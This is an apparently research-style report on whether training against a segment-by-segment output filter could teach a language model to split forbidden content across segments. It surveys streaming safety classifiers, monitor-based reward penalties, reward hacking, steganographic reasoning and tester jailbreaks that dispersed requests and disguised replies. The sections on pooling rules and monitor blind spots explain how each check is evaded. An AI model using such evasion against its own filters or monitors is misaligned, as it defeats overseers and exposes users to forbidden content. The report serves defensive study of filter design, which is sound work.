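# Could a language model learn to spread forbidden content across segments so that a segment filter misses it?

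## Segment filters, training pressure and the question

A segment filter checks a language model's output one segment at a time, while the model is still writing, and judges each segment separately. Companies that run chatbots use such filters, among other checks, to keep users from seeing content their rules forbid, such as weapons instructions or private data. A segment filter can in principle miss forbidden content that no single segment reveals. If developers also train the model against the filter's verdicts, the model might learn by trial and error to distribute forbidden content over several segments so that each one passes, even if nobody intended this. This report calls that behavior spreading. Whether training could produce it depends on what the filter reads, what the training rewards, and which other ways of satisfying the filter are easier for the model to find.

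### Why services check unfinished replies

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, a paper on checking replies sentence by sentence, write the step as

yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

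where x is the user's request and yₜ is the token at step t. The model conditions every token on the request and on everything it has written so far. A segment filter lacks that memory, so something in the first paragraph of a reply can shape the tenth while the filter treats the two as unrelated.

Most services stream their replies, sending out text as the model produces it. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a developer guide to the company's filtering toolkit, explains that users judge speed largely by the wait for the first token, which streaming shortens without making the model any faster. A service that waits to check the complete reply loses this benefit. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a service that shows text at once and checks it afterwards leaks harmful text before withdrawing it. Withdrawal is a weak remedy, and *Withholding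 the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) treats each release as irreversible. By that standard, a check that recognises a forbidden pattern only after the pattern's last piece has gone out has failed, even if it identifies the pattern correctly.

Some services compromise by checking output in segments. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to do this in Amazon's Bedrock service. By default, Bedrock holds back each segment until the check finishes, which adds some delay. In the other mode, it sends segments immediately, checks them in the background and blocks only what comes later. NVIDIA's toolkit shows text before checking it by default. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns developers that partial replies may be harder to evaluate, and the company's own moderation scores arrive only once the full output exists.

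### Four views a check can have

How often a check runs and how much it reads are separate choices. A check can run after every sentence and still read everything from the beginning. How much it reads is what matters for spreading, and there are four main possibilities.

A filter with the narrowest view checks each segment alone. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to reveal that an unreleased product is called Blue Heron. If one segment ends in "Blue" and the next begins with "Heron", the filter never checks text that contains the full name.

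Overlapping segments fix that failure. In the default settings of NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the filter reads tokens 1 to 200, then tokens 151 to 400, reading the 50 tokens before the boundary twice. At least one check therefore contains the whole of any phrase of up to 51 tokens. No single check contains both halves of a statement if they are several paragraphs apart, and a longer overlap raises the length limit without removing it.

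A check that reads the whole reply so far has every piece available, though it must still recognise that they belong together. The widest check also reads the user's request. If a user asks whether the next product is called Blue Heron and the chatbot answers "Yes", a check that reads only the reply has nothing to find. At each sentence boundary, the guard built by Yu and colleagues reads both the request and the reply so far.

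*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives some idea of how much it helps a filter to see the request. The paper compares Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier for requests and another that judged replies in isolation, with a single classifier that judges the reply in light of the request. Hired testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and 2 in about 226,000 against the new one, roughly half the rate. The new system used about 50% more compute. Its rate is based on only two weaknesses, and its classifier was also the larger model, so seeing the request may not explain all of the improvement.

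Strictly speaking, only checks with one of the two narrower views are segment filters. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) call what a check can read its observation window. They prove that no detector, however capable, can tell harmful fragments from ordinary ones if they look the same within that window.

### How training could act on a blind spot

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each reply a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make replies with higher rewards more likely. This doesn't require showing the model a better reply or explaining the score. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible replies.

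Rewards are hard to specify, so a model can earn a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is usually called reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to solve programming problems, and a loophole let it overwrite the function that tested its solutions. On the standard set of problems, the model ended up exploiting the loophole in every training run without a monitor.

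A natural response is to add a monitor, meaning any rule or model that flags unwanted output, and to subtract something from the reward when it fires:

reward = task reward − λ × monitor penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the monitor's penalty relative to the task reward. For a segment filter, the penalty might be 1 if the filter flags any segment and 0 otherwise. Suppose two replies contain the same forbidden content and earn the same task reward, but one states the content openly and is flagged, while the other spreads it so that every segment passes. The spread-out reply then scores higher by λ.

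The experiment by Wong and colleagues shows that a monitor's effect on training depends heavily on the kind of mistakes it makes. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that ran at all earned 0.5, so a successful hack earned 3.5. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the monitor is right 90% of the time, with its errors falling at random. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a mistaken penalty 10% of the time, earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. But if the model finds a form of the hack that the monitor reliably misses, the hack earns the full 3.5. In the actual training runs, simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training. A segment filter is vulnerable to reliable evasion because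 it always misses whatever lies outside its view.

Raising λ is at best a partial fix. In the same study, light penalties failed to stop the hacking at all, while heavier ones suppressed more of it but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. With a double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into returning only wrong answers.

Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the new policy close to the original model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) If β is the weight of this term and training reached its mathematical optimum, the probability of each reply would be proportional to

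original probability × exp(reward / β)

According to the formula, the rarer the spread-out reply is in the original model relative to the open one, the larger λ must be for it to become the more common of the two. If the original model produces it a million times less often, λ must exceed about 13.8 × β, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Real training stops short of the optimum and can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce.

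### When a verdict reaches training

A filter that only blocks text at deployment doesn't change the model, so any content that gets past it does so by accident or because a user arranged it. Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, work this way. They guard the model but aren't used as a reward to train it.

The penalty in the reward formula is the most direct way for a verdict to affect training, but there are others, such as discarding flagged replies from the training data. No reply then loses points, but the open version is removed, while a spread-out reply that passes stays in the data and earns its task reward. Wong and colleagues tried this with two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. Discarding the replies it flagged prevented the model from shifting those activations to escape it, but some runs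 still settled on hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. Discarding brought no benefit when the monitor was another language model acting as judge.

A monitor can also label data for later training. Li and colleagues used their streaming monitor this way to improve a model's safety training, with good results on harmlessness. Developers may also train several candidate models and release the one that the filter flags least. This is a form of selection too, but choosing among a handful of models exerts far less pressure than scoring many thousands of replies. A monitor's verdict can also enter training by mistake. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of a model's written reasoning into its grading among the ways developers may lose the ability to monitor that reasoning.

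### What spreading would require

For a model to learn spreading, four things have to hold together:

1. Something in training still rewards the forbidden content.
2. The filter's verdict affects training.
3. Trial and error comes upon spread-out versions.
4. Some reader can put the pieces together.

Unless the content continues to earn reward, training gives the model no incentive to keep producing it in any form. The reward can be unintended, since a grader that scores replies for helpfulness may give more points to a complete answer to a dangerous question than to a partial one.

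Whether training finds a reply that spreads forbidden content across segments depends partly on how many replies are sampled. Wong and colleagues' programming runs scored 256 replies at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. A reply with a fixed one-in-a-million chance of being sampled each time would have had only about a 10% chance of appearing even once. But that chance can rise during training. If the penalty grows with the number of flagged segments, a reply that spreads the content only partly has fewer flagged segments and so already scores better than one that states it openly. Training can then move gradually toward replies that spread it fully.

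Spreading content across segments earns a task reward only if something that affects the reward can still extract the content. That might be a grader that reads the whole reply, a program that assembles the output, or the model itself, using its earlier text to reach a final answer. If the grader saw only one segment at a time, as the filter does, spreading would hide the content from both and earn no more reward than leaving it out.

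### Other ways to lower the penalty

A model trained against a monitor can lower its penalty in at least five ways besides spreading content across segments, and several of them are much closer to what the model already does.

A model trained against a segment filter can drop the forbidden content, which is what the developers want. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two monitors used in the reward kept hacking low in all three training runs, and afterwards they still flagged nearly all the examples of hacking they were shown. This result is hard to reconcile with the evasion that Wong and colleagues saw, but it at least shows that training against a monitor does not always lead to evasion.

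A model can satisfy a safety filter by refusing requests. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a model rewarded only for a safety classifier's approval came to refuse more than 95% of the requests in a mostly harmful test set. Ordinary chatbots often refuse requests, so a model in training discovers refusals immediately by trial and error.

A model can continue a behaviour but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports this in two of three settings even without a monitor in the reward, and reports that adding one made the problem worse. Pressure from a monitor is therefore not the only possible cause of these omissions.

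The model can justify the content. Wong and colleagues found that when models were trained against a language-model judge, 29% of their hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. Any one such feature correlated very weakly with the judge's errors, so explanations alone account for little of the judge's failure. Still, three other judges not used in the training also lost about a third of their accuracy on the same outputs.

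Finally, it can encode the content in words or signs that the monitor does not recognise. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought*, produced this behaviour by penalising particular words that a model needed for its reasoning. Encoding is the most similar of these behaviours to spreading, because the content survives and some reader must recover it. However, substituting a single word is a smaller change than reorganising a reply across segments.

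The eight cases below test different parts of this account. Four of them involve training, but their monitors read a complete reply, a written chain of reasoning or internal activations, so they provide only indirect evidence about segment filters.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A word-pattern filter and a phrase cut at a segment boundary | Whether a fixed rule can miss split content; no training |
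| Classifiers that judge a reply while it is being written | What a learned check gains from earlier text; the generator does not train against it |
| When no single segment carries the harm | Whether separate pieces can pass when a later step assembles them |
| How much ordinary text can hide, and who can read it | Whether a suitable reader exists, and how much could reach it |
| Training against a list of banned words | Continuing reward, a verdict in training and discovery, with the model as its own reader |
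| Training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Continuing reward and a verdict in training: does the behaviour stop, or only the mention of it? |
| Training against a detector that reads internal activations | Continuing reward, a verdict in training and discovery of what the detector misses |
| Using a safety classifier as the reward | A verdict in training when little or nothing rewards the forbidden content |

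## A word-pattern filter and a phrase cut at a segment boundary

The simplest output filter is a fixed list of word patterns. If it checks each segment separately, it misses a phrase, such as "Blue Heron", that is split across a boundary. Frost studies this case without a learned classifier or training, and proves that a filter can catch split phrases by carrying a small amount of information from each segment to the next.

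### Checking before release

Each rule in Frost's system consists of two patterns. A reply breaks the rule once both patterns have appeared in it, in either order and at any distance apart. The text arrives in pieces of any size, and Frost assumes that an adversary can choose both the text and where it is cut.

The release boundary is the point at which a piece of text goes out to the user. Before each piece crosses it, the filter has to do three things in order:

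1. Add the new piece to the text so far.
2. Look for the first rule on the list whose two patterns both occur in that text.
3. If there is such a rule, withhold the piece and end the reply. Otherwise, send the piece.

The order matters because the service cannot take back a piece it has sent. In January 2025, when users asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen Square, it started to type out an answer about the massacre, then deleted the text and displayed a stock refusal (Fortune, 2025). A learned guard can also check text before release. Yu and colleagues built one that displays only sentences it has already checked.

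A filter that rereads the whole reply before each segment is released never misses a phrase because a segment boundary splits it, since the filter always works on the joined text. Frost uses this procedure as the standard of correctness and examines whether a filter can reach the same decisions without rereading any text.

### "Color" and "shape" in four pieces

The paper's worked example is a harmless rule that forbids a reply from containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. A word ends where the next character is not a letter, digit or underscore, or where the text ends. At the end of a segment, the filter doesn't yet have the next character, so it can't tell whether a word that runs up to the boundary is complete. Frost therefore distinguishes a provisional match, which holds only if the text ends there, from a stable match, which no later text can undo.

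| New piece | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | provisional match | no match | send |
| "s" and a space | colors | no match | no match | send |
| "color" and a space | colors color | stable match | no match | send |
| "shape" | colors color shape | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

The first piece matches "color" only because nothing follows it yet. The "s" in the second piece changes the word to "colors", which no longer matches. In the third piece, the space after "color" makes the match permanent. The fourth piece completes the rule, so the user never receives it.

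A filter that recorded the first match as permanent would wrongly block the text "colors shape", which does not contain the word "color". A filter that waited for every match to become stable would send "shape" before establishing that it was a whole word. Intel's *Scanning for Patterns*, part of the documentation for the pattern-matching library Hyperscan, describes this kind of delay. Hyperscan saves its state between blocks of a stream, but if a match depends on where a word ends, it may not report the match until the next block arrives. The delay is harmless in an ordinary search but too long for a service that sends each block to the user as soon as the search finds no match.

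Frost's filter withholds the fourth piece even though an "s" might have come next and turned the word into "shapes". Schneider gave the general reason in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that can stop a program but has no information about its future must judge the steps taken so far, because the program might end there. If those steps alone break the rule, the monitor must stop the program, even if some continuation would have made the whole run acceptable.

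The position of the cuts can therefore make a text filter stricter but never more lenient. After the word "color", the word "shapes" passes if it arrives in one piece, but a cut before the final "s" leaves "shape", which triggers a block. A reply that contains both forbidden words always triggers the rule by its last piece, wherever the cuts fall.

### Why a fixed overlap is not enough

A service needs very little memory to catch a phrase of known length. vLLM, a program for running language models, can hold back the latest characters of a reply so that a stop string (a phrase that ends the reply) doesn't appear in the streamed text. If the phrase has n characters, holding back the latest n − 1 is always enough.

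Overlapping segments rely on the same idea, so they work only up to a length limit, but many useful patterns have no maximum length. Suppose the company with the secret product forbids "Blue" followed by "Heron" anywhere later on the same line. The gap between the two words can always be longer than the overlap, so Frost concludes that no fixed overlap is enough for all the patterns the filter supports.

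A finite automaton solves the problem. It is a procedure with a fixed set of states that reads one character or event at a time and moves between states according to a table. One of Schneider's examples uses two states to enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits sending, and the first file read moves it to a state that doesn't. How long ago the program read the file doesn't matter, because the current state records whether it has read one.

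The rule about "Blue" and "Heron" needs ten states. Four record progress through the letters of "Blue", five record progress through "Heron" once "Blue" has appeared on the line, and one marks a complete match. A line break before the match is complete returns the automaton to its first state. The filter has to store only its current state, however many characters separate the two words.

### The equivalence theorem

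Frost converts each pattern into a nondeterministic automaton, which can occupy several states at once to follow several partial matches. Between pieces, the filter stores the set of occupied states, the last character, and whether a stable match has occurred. At a release boundary, it copies this information and evaluates the copy as if the text had ended. This can produce a provisional match, while the filter keeps the original ready for the next character.

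To state the theorem, let cⱼ be the j-th piece and xⱼ = c₁c₂ … cⱼ the text so far. Let F(xⱼ) be the first rule on the list whose two patterns both occur in xⱼ, or "none" if there is no such rule. A filter that rereads everything starts with B₀ = none and then decides

Bⱼ = Bⱼ₋₁ if that was already a block, and otherwise Bⱼ = F(xⱼ).

Frost proves that the filter with carried state reaches the same decision Bⱼ at every boundary up to and including the first block. This holds for every rule list in the supported pattern language, every finite text and every way of cutting the text into segments.

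The proof begins with a single pattern and proceeds one character at a time. Before any text arrives, the stored set of states is correct because there are no partial matches to record. If the set is correct for the text so far, it remains correct after the next character. Any partial match that includes this character either began earlier, in which case its state is already in the set, or begins here, in which case the filter adds a starting state. Cuts don't affect this argument because they only group the same characters differently.

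A second induction, over the pieces, assumes that the two methods agreed before the current piece. If they had already blocked the reply, both continue to block it. If not, they agree on which patterns have now occurred, so either both select the same rule or neither selects one, and they withhold the same piece.

Patterns can include letters, character classes, alternatives, repetition and word boundaries, all in plain ASCII text. Frost notes that extensions such as backreferences, which require the same stretch of text to occur again, would need a new proof. The method builds on existing techniques. Hyperscan already carried matching state across blocks, and the paper states that it doesn't introduce a new matching algorithm. It contributes a combination of paired patterns, provisional matches and an order of priority among rules, and a proof that the right piece stays unsent.

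### Tests and running times

Frost is the paper's only author and the founder of HEOSSI, a Singapore company whose product Bee uses this filter. Readers can check the proof themselves, so Frost's commercial interest matters more for the tests and timings. HEOSSI keeps its production rules private, so Frost repeated the tests with a substitute set of rules and released that set with the test code.

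The tests compared a Python version of the filter, a separately written TypeScript version and the method that rereads everything. For each set of rules, Frost generated 10,000 texts, including near misses and unusual characters, and cut each in 10 random ways. Frost also took texts known to break the rules and split them at every possible character. This produced 101,653 cases for the production rules and 100,345 for the public set, and the three programs never disagreed. Because the theorem already covers every possible text, these results are mainly evidence that the programs implement the filter correctly.

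Carrying state was not always faster than rereading. The table shows median times in milliseconds for checking 16,384 characters of harmless text, a little under 3,000 English words, on one computer. Both methods ran in Python, and the rereading method used Python's built-in pattern matcher.

| Characters per piece | Carried state | Rereading everything |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 | 769.5 |
| 32 | 31.4 | 192.7 |
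| 64 | 30.2 | 96.6 |
| 128 | 29.6 | 48.4 |
| 512 | 29.4 | 12.4 |

The pattern follows from how much text each method scans. Rereading a text of n characters in pieces of c characters means scanning a total of n(n/c + 1)/2 characters. For the 16,384 characters here, that is about 2.1 million with pieces of 64 and about 270,000 with pieces of 512. Frost's filter scans each character once, but these times imply that it takes about 40 times as long per character as the built-in matcher, so rereading is more than twice as fast with pieces of 512. The default segments in NVIDIA's toolkit are longer, at roughly 800 characters.

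For a service that sends long pieces, rereading everything may therefore be the better choice, and by definition it gives the same protection. Even the slowest result was about three quarters of a second in total for a whole reply, which a model may take much longer to write. The carried state is more useful when pieces are very short or replies are very long, because doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the running time with a carried state but roughly quadruples it with rereading.

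Either method works only if the service keeps its memory intact for the whole reply. Frost requires a separate state for each reply and forbids changing the rules partway through a reply. If another server takes over, the new server has to start again from the saved text.

### What carried state leaves open

Such a filter removes one incentive for a model in training to spread content. It flags a listed pattern even when a boundary cuts it, so splitting the pattern no longer avoids the penalty. This solves the problem of plain splitting for known patterns, with little overhead. The penalty still favours replies that convey the same content without the listed words, and Frost states that the filter can miss paraphrases and lookalike characters. Memory also doesn't help with harm that no pattern describes.

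The theorem also guarantees only that the filter withholds the piece that completes a pattern. If a service released one character at a time, a filter for the exact name would let "Blue Hero" through and withhold the "n". A service can prevent this for phrases of limited length by holding characters back, as vLLM does for stop strings. For patterns of unlimited length, it might have to hold back the rest of the reply.

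Longer memory may also produce more false positives, which Frost doesn't measure. In a long reply, "color" and "shape" are more likely to appear innocently in unrelated paragraphs, and a filter that keeps every stable match will block the reply anyway. The production system has only four rules, which Frost describes as a small backstop to broader moderation.

Schneider's analysis implies that any monitor that only observes a reply as it unfolds cannot enforce exactly the rule "reveal nothing about the secret". Whether a reply reveals the secret depends partly on what the reply would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor has only the reply that the model actually wrote. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that keeps the secret from being revealed, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but that rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

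## Classifiers that judge a reply while it is being written

Even a pattern filter that keeps all the earlier text misses anything its patterns don't describe. A classifier, here a model trained on labelled examples to score text for harmfulness, can detect a forbidden subject in wording that nobody listed. Its success depends on how much of the conversation it is given and how the service combines a long series of scores into one decision. Anthropic has tested two generations of such classifiers against people who deliberately spread out or disguised forbidden content.

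### Anthropic's 2025 design

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system with one classifier for requests and another for replies. Both were based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. One such list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write example requests and replies, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these and on translated, paraphrased and disguised versions of them.

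After every token, the output classifier scored the whole reply so far, and the system stopped the reply if the score crossed a threshold. Splitting a statement between two segments therefore didn't by itself hide it from the classifier. But the output classifier didn't read the request, so it could miss a reply that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic relied on the input classifier to prevent this, and trained it to block requests that tried to set up a code or otherwise make the reply unintelligible on its own.

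Anthropic tested an early version by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets around a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. It offered up to $15,000 for one. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Frost's rule of checking each piece before releasing it would have prevented this.

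The early version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### What the separate classifiers missed

Cunningham and colleagues continued the testing and found two weaknesses. Testers could spread a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that it made no sense without the request. When the two were combined, the input classifier couldn't recognise the request and the output classifier couldn't interpret the reply.

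Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which checks the request and then reads each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation. It needed no special training. The team applied an existing input classifier to the growing conversation and stored its intermediate calculations so that each check didn't have to start from the beginning.

Dispersed requests often became detectable once the model started to answer, because the model had to put the pieces together and the result resembled text the classifier had learned to block. Similarly, if a model spreads forbidden content across segments but reassembles it anywhere in its visible text, a check that reads all of that text might catch it. But if the user assembles the pieces after the reply ends, the check has to recognise them while they are still separate.

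Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the separate classifiers and 2 in the exchange classifier, though they made only about a third as many attempts on the latter. A weakness counted as serious if one strategy produced answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

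If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

### What disguise costs the model

Dispersing and disguising content also made the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two strategies that broke up the request and disguised the reply, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would give 25%, so the first strategy removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

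For a model in training, lower accuracy means less task reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a filter always flags the open version of a reply and never the disguised one. The milder disguise loses 0.252 points of task reward on average, so it earns more total reward than the open version only if the penalty λ for a flag exceeds 0.252. For the harsher disguise, λ must exceed 0.419.

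The model loses this much ability when it follows an unfamiliar instruction without practice, and training might well reduce the loss. One of the two strategies already reduces ability much less than the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find strategies that preserve more of the model's ability.

### A cheap first check on everything

Anthropic reduced the large amount of computation the exchange classifier needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges without causing a refusal, because its flags only trigger a second check.

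The first cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Testers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

The final system uses an activation probe as its first stage. As a language model produces a token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

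score at token t = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The paper's figures imply that, for an example model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 1/20,000 as much computation per token as a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe reads the activations at only one token, but the model computed those activations from the request and everything it had written so far. The probe's score can therefore depend on much more text than a segment filter's can.

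When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with a classifier did better than two classifiers combined, apparently because the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes. In real traffic the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the classifier can't correct the probe's mistakes on the rest.

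Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Most of that improvement came before the exchange classifier was introduced, because Anthropic's newer version of the two-classifier design had already reached 0.073%. The final system needed 3.5% as much computation as the newer two-classifier version.

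Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses in that many attempts. The final system is probably at least as robust as the earlier ones, but one weakness is too little data to show how large any improvement is.

### How to combine the scores

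Frequent checks create frequent chances to be wrong. Suppose each check wrongly flags harmless text 0.5% of the time and the errors are independent. A harmless reply that goes through 16 checks then has a 7.7% chance of a false flag. Designers therefore often combine, or pool, several scores before they act. They have several rules to choose from:

- **Maximum:** flag the reply if any one score reaches the threshold.
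- **Mean:** average all the scores, which for the complete reply is possible only at the end.
- **Sliding-window mean:** average only the latest few scores.
- **Running sum:** add up all the scores since the reply began. A count of flagged tokens is a simple version of this.

Anthropic trained its probe with a sliding window of 16 tokens. In deployment, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into one stored number so that older scores gradually count for less.

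Whether spread-out evidence passes the filter can depend on the rule applied to the segment scores. In the example below, a classifier scores each segment separately from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). The threshold is 0.5 for a single score or a mean, and 1.5 for the running sum. In each of the first three replies, the scores add up to 1.6.

| Reply | Segment scores | Maximum | Mean of complete reply | Mean of two neighbours | Running sum |
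|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | caught (0.8) | passes (0.2) | caught (0.8) | caught (1.6) |
| Separated | 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | caught (0.8) | passes (0.2) | passes (0.4) | caught (1.6) |
| Even | 0.2 in each of 8 segments | passes (0.2) | passes (0.2) | passes (0.2) | caught (1.6) |
| Long and harmless | 0.05 in each of 40 segments | passes (0.05) | passes (0.05) | passes (0.05) | caught (2.0) |

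Only the running sum catches the even reply, and it does so at the last segment. The separated reply gets past the sliding window because each strong score has a zero on either side. Cunningham and colleagues accept this risk to reduce false alarms, since they expect truly harmful content to raise the score over many neighbouring tokens.

The running sum also has a serious fault, which is that it flags the long harmless reply at segment 30 because small errors add up. A service could raise the threshold in proportion to the length of the reply, but the running sum would then amount to a mean and would again miss the even reply.

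If such a score became part of a training reward, the model could lower its penalty by spreading the same evidence evenly when the rule takes the maximum, but not when it takes the running sum.

The example assumes that each segment's score is independent of the others. A classifier that reads the whole reply so far could give the even reply rising scores, such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and then the maximum would catch it too. This is a stronger form of memory than pooling, which can add up faint signals but can't recover a meaning that appears only when the segments are read together. If every segment looks exactly like harmless text, as in the case that Hu and Wang analyse, the separate scores contain no signal to add up.

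### Four streaming guards

Training a streaming guard, unlike training a classifier of finished replies, requires deciding what score a harmless opening should get if the reply later turns harmful. If half the training replies that begin with a certain harmless sentence become harmful, a classifier that learns to predict the final label at every token will give that sentence a score of 0.5. Anthropic trained its 2025 output classifier this way. For the later probe, it changed the training so that the tokens with the highest harm scores counted most, which let the probe give a harmless opening a low score with almost no training penalty.

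Four other guards all read the request and the whole reply so far, so none is a segment filter. They differ mainly in what their scores mean, what else they keep between checks, and when they act.

| Guard | What it keeps besides the text | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | a count of flagged tokens | when the count reaches a set number |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | the label of the previous token | after two unsafe tokens in a row |
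| StreamGuard | its previous forecast | after two high forecasts in a row |
| SentGuard | nothing | at the end of a sentence, before the user sees it |

For the **Streaming Content Monitor**, Li and colleagues labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence of their training data as harmful. The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens, wherever they occur. Raising k increased precision (the share of flagged replies that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98, but reduced recall (the share of harmful replies that were flagged) from about 0.99 to 0.91.

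The guard reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 after reading 18% of a reply on average. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless replies. Training on unfinished text greatly reduced false flags. When Li and colleagues applied an ordinary classifier of the same size, trained only on complete replies, to partial ones, it wrongly flagged 37% of harmless replies. The largest version of their guard wrongly flagged about 2%.

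A running count seems well suited to spread-out content, but this test provides little evidence of that because nearly half the sentences in the harmful replies were themselves harmful. The guard therefore rarely had to combine weak signals over a long text.

**Qwen3Guard-Stream** is designed to detect the exact token at which a reply becomes unsafe. To label the training data, the Qwen Team had several models continue each reply from many points. A token marked the boundary if at least 85% of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text up to that token as unsafe. Everything before the boundary was labeled safe.

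The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that in about 86% of 813 unsafe replies, the guard's first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Detection was harder when the output included the model's written reasoning, where the guard found unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Across the standard benchmarks, the guard scored about two points below the version that reads complete replies. The team also used that version as a training reward.

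*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard trained to forecast how harmful a reply will become. For each partial reply in the training data, four models wrote four continuations each. A Qwen3Guard model judged all 16, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. A harmless sentence therefore gets a high score if it usually leads to harmful continuations.

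On the same 813 replies, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and missed 4.9% altogether. The comparable version of Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. Their F1 scores were 97.5 and 95.9 out of 100, but every reply in this test was unsafe, so these scores don't measure false alarms. Both guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a separate set of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones.

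The choice between mean and maximum also mattered for simulated continuations, not just for tokens. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the guard to predict the worst of the 16 continuations, it missed only 3.8% of the unsafe replies, but its false positive rate rose to 6.8%.

Forecasting could help against forbidden content spread across segments, because the guard may react before all the pieces have appeared. But the forecasts reflect how ordinary Llama and Qwen models continue a text, and a generator that had learned an unusual way to distribute content might continue in ways these models rarely do.

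**SentGuard**, built by Yu and colleagues, delays the display by one sentence. While the generator writes the next sentence, the guard checks the text up to the end of the current one, and the user sees the current sentence only if the text passes. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, the generator takes longer than that to write a sentence, so only the final check adds any delay. If the generator had to stop for every check, an average reply would take 576 milliseconds longer.

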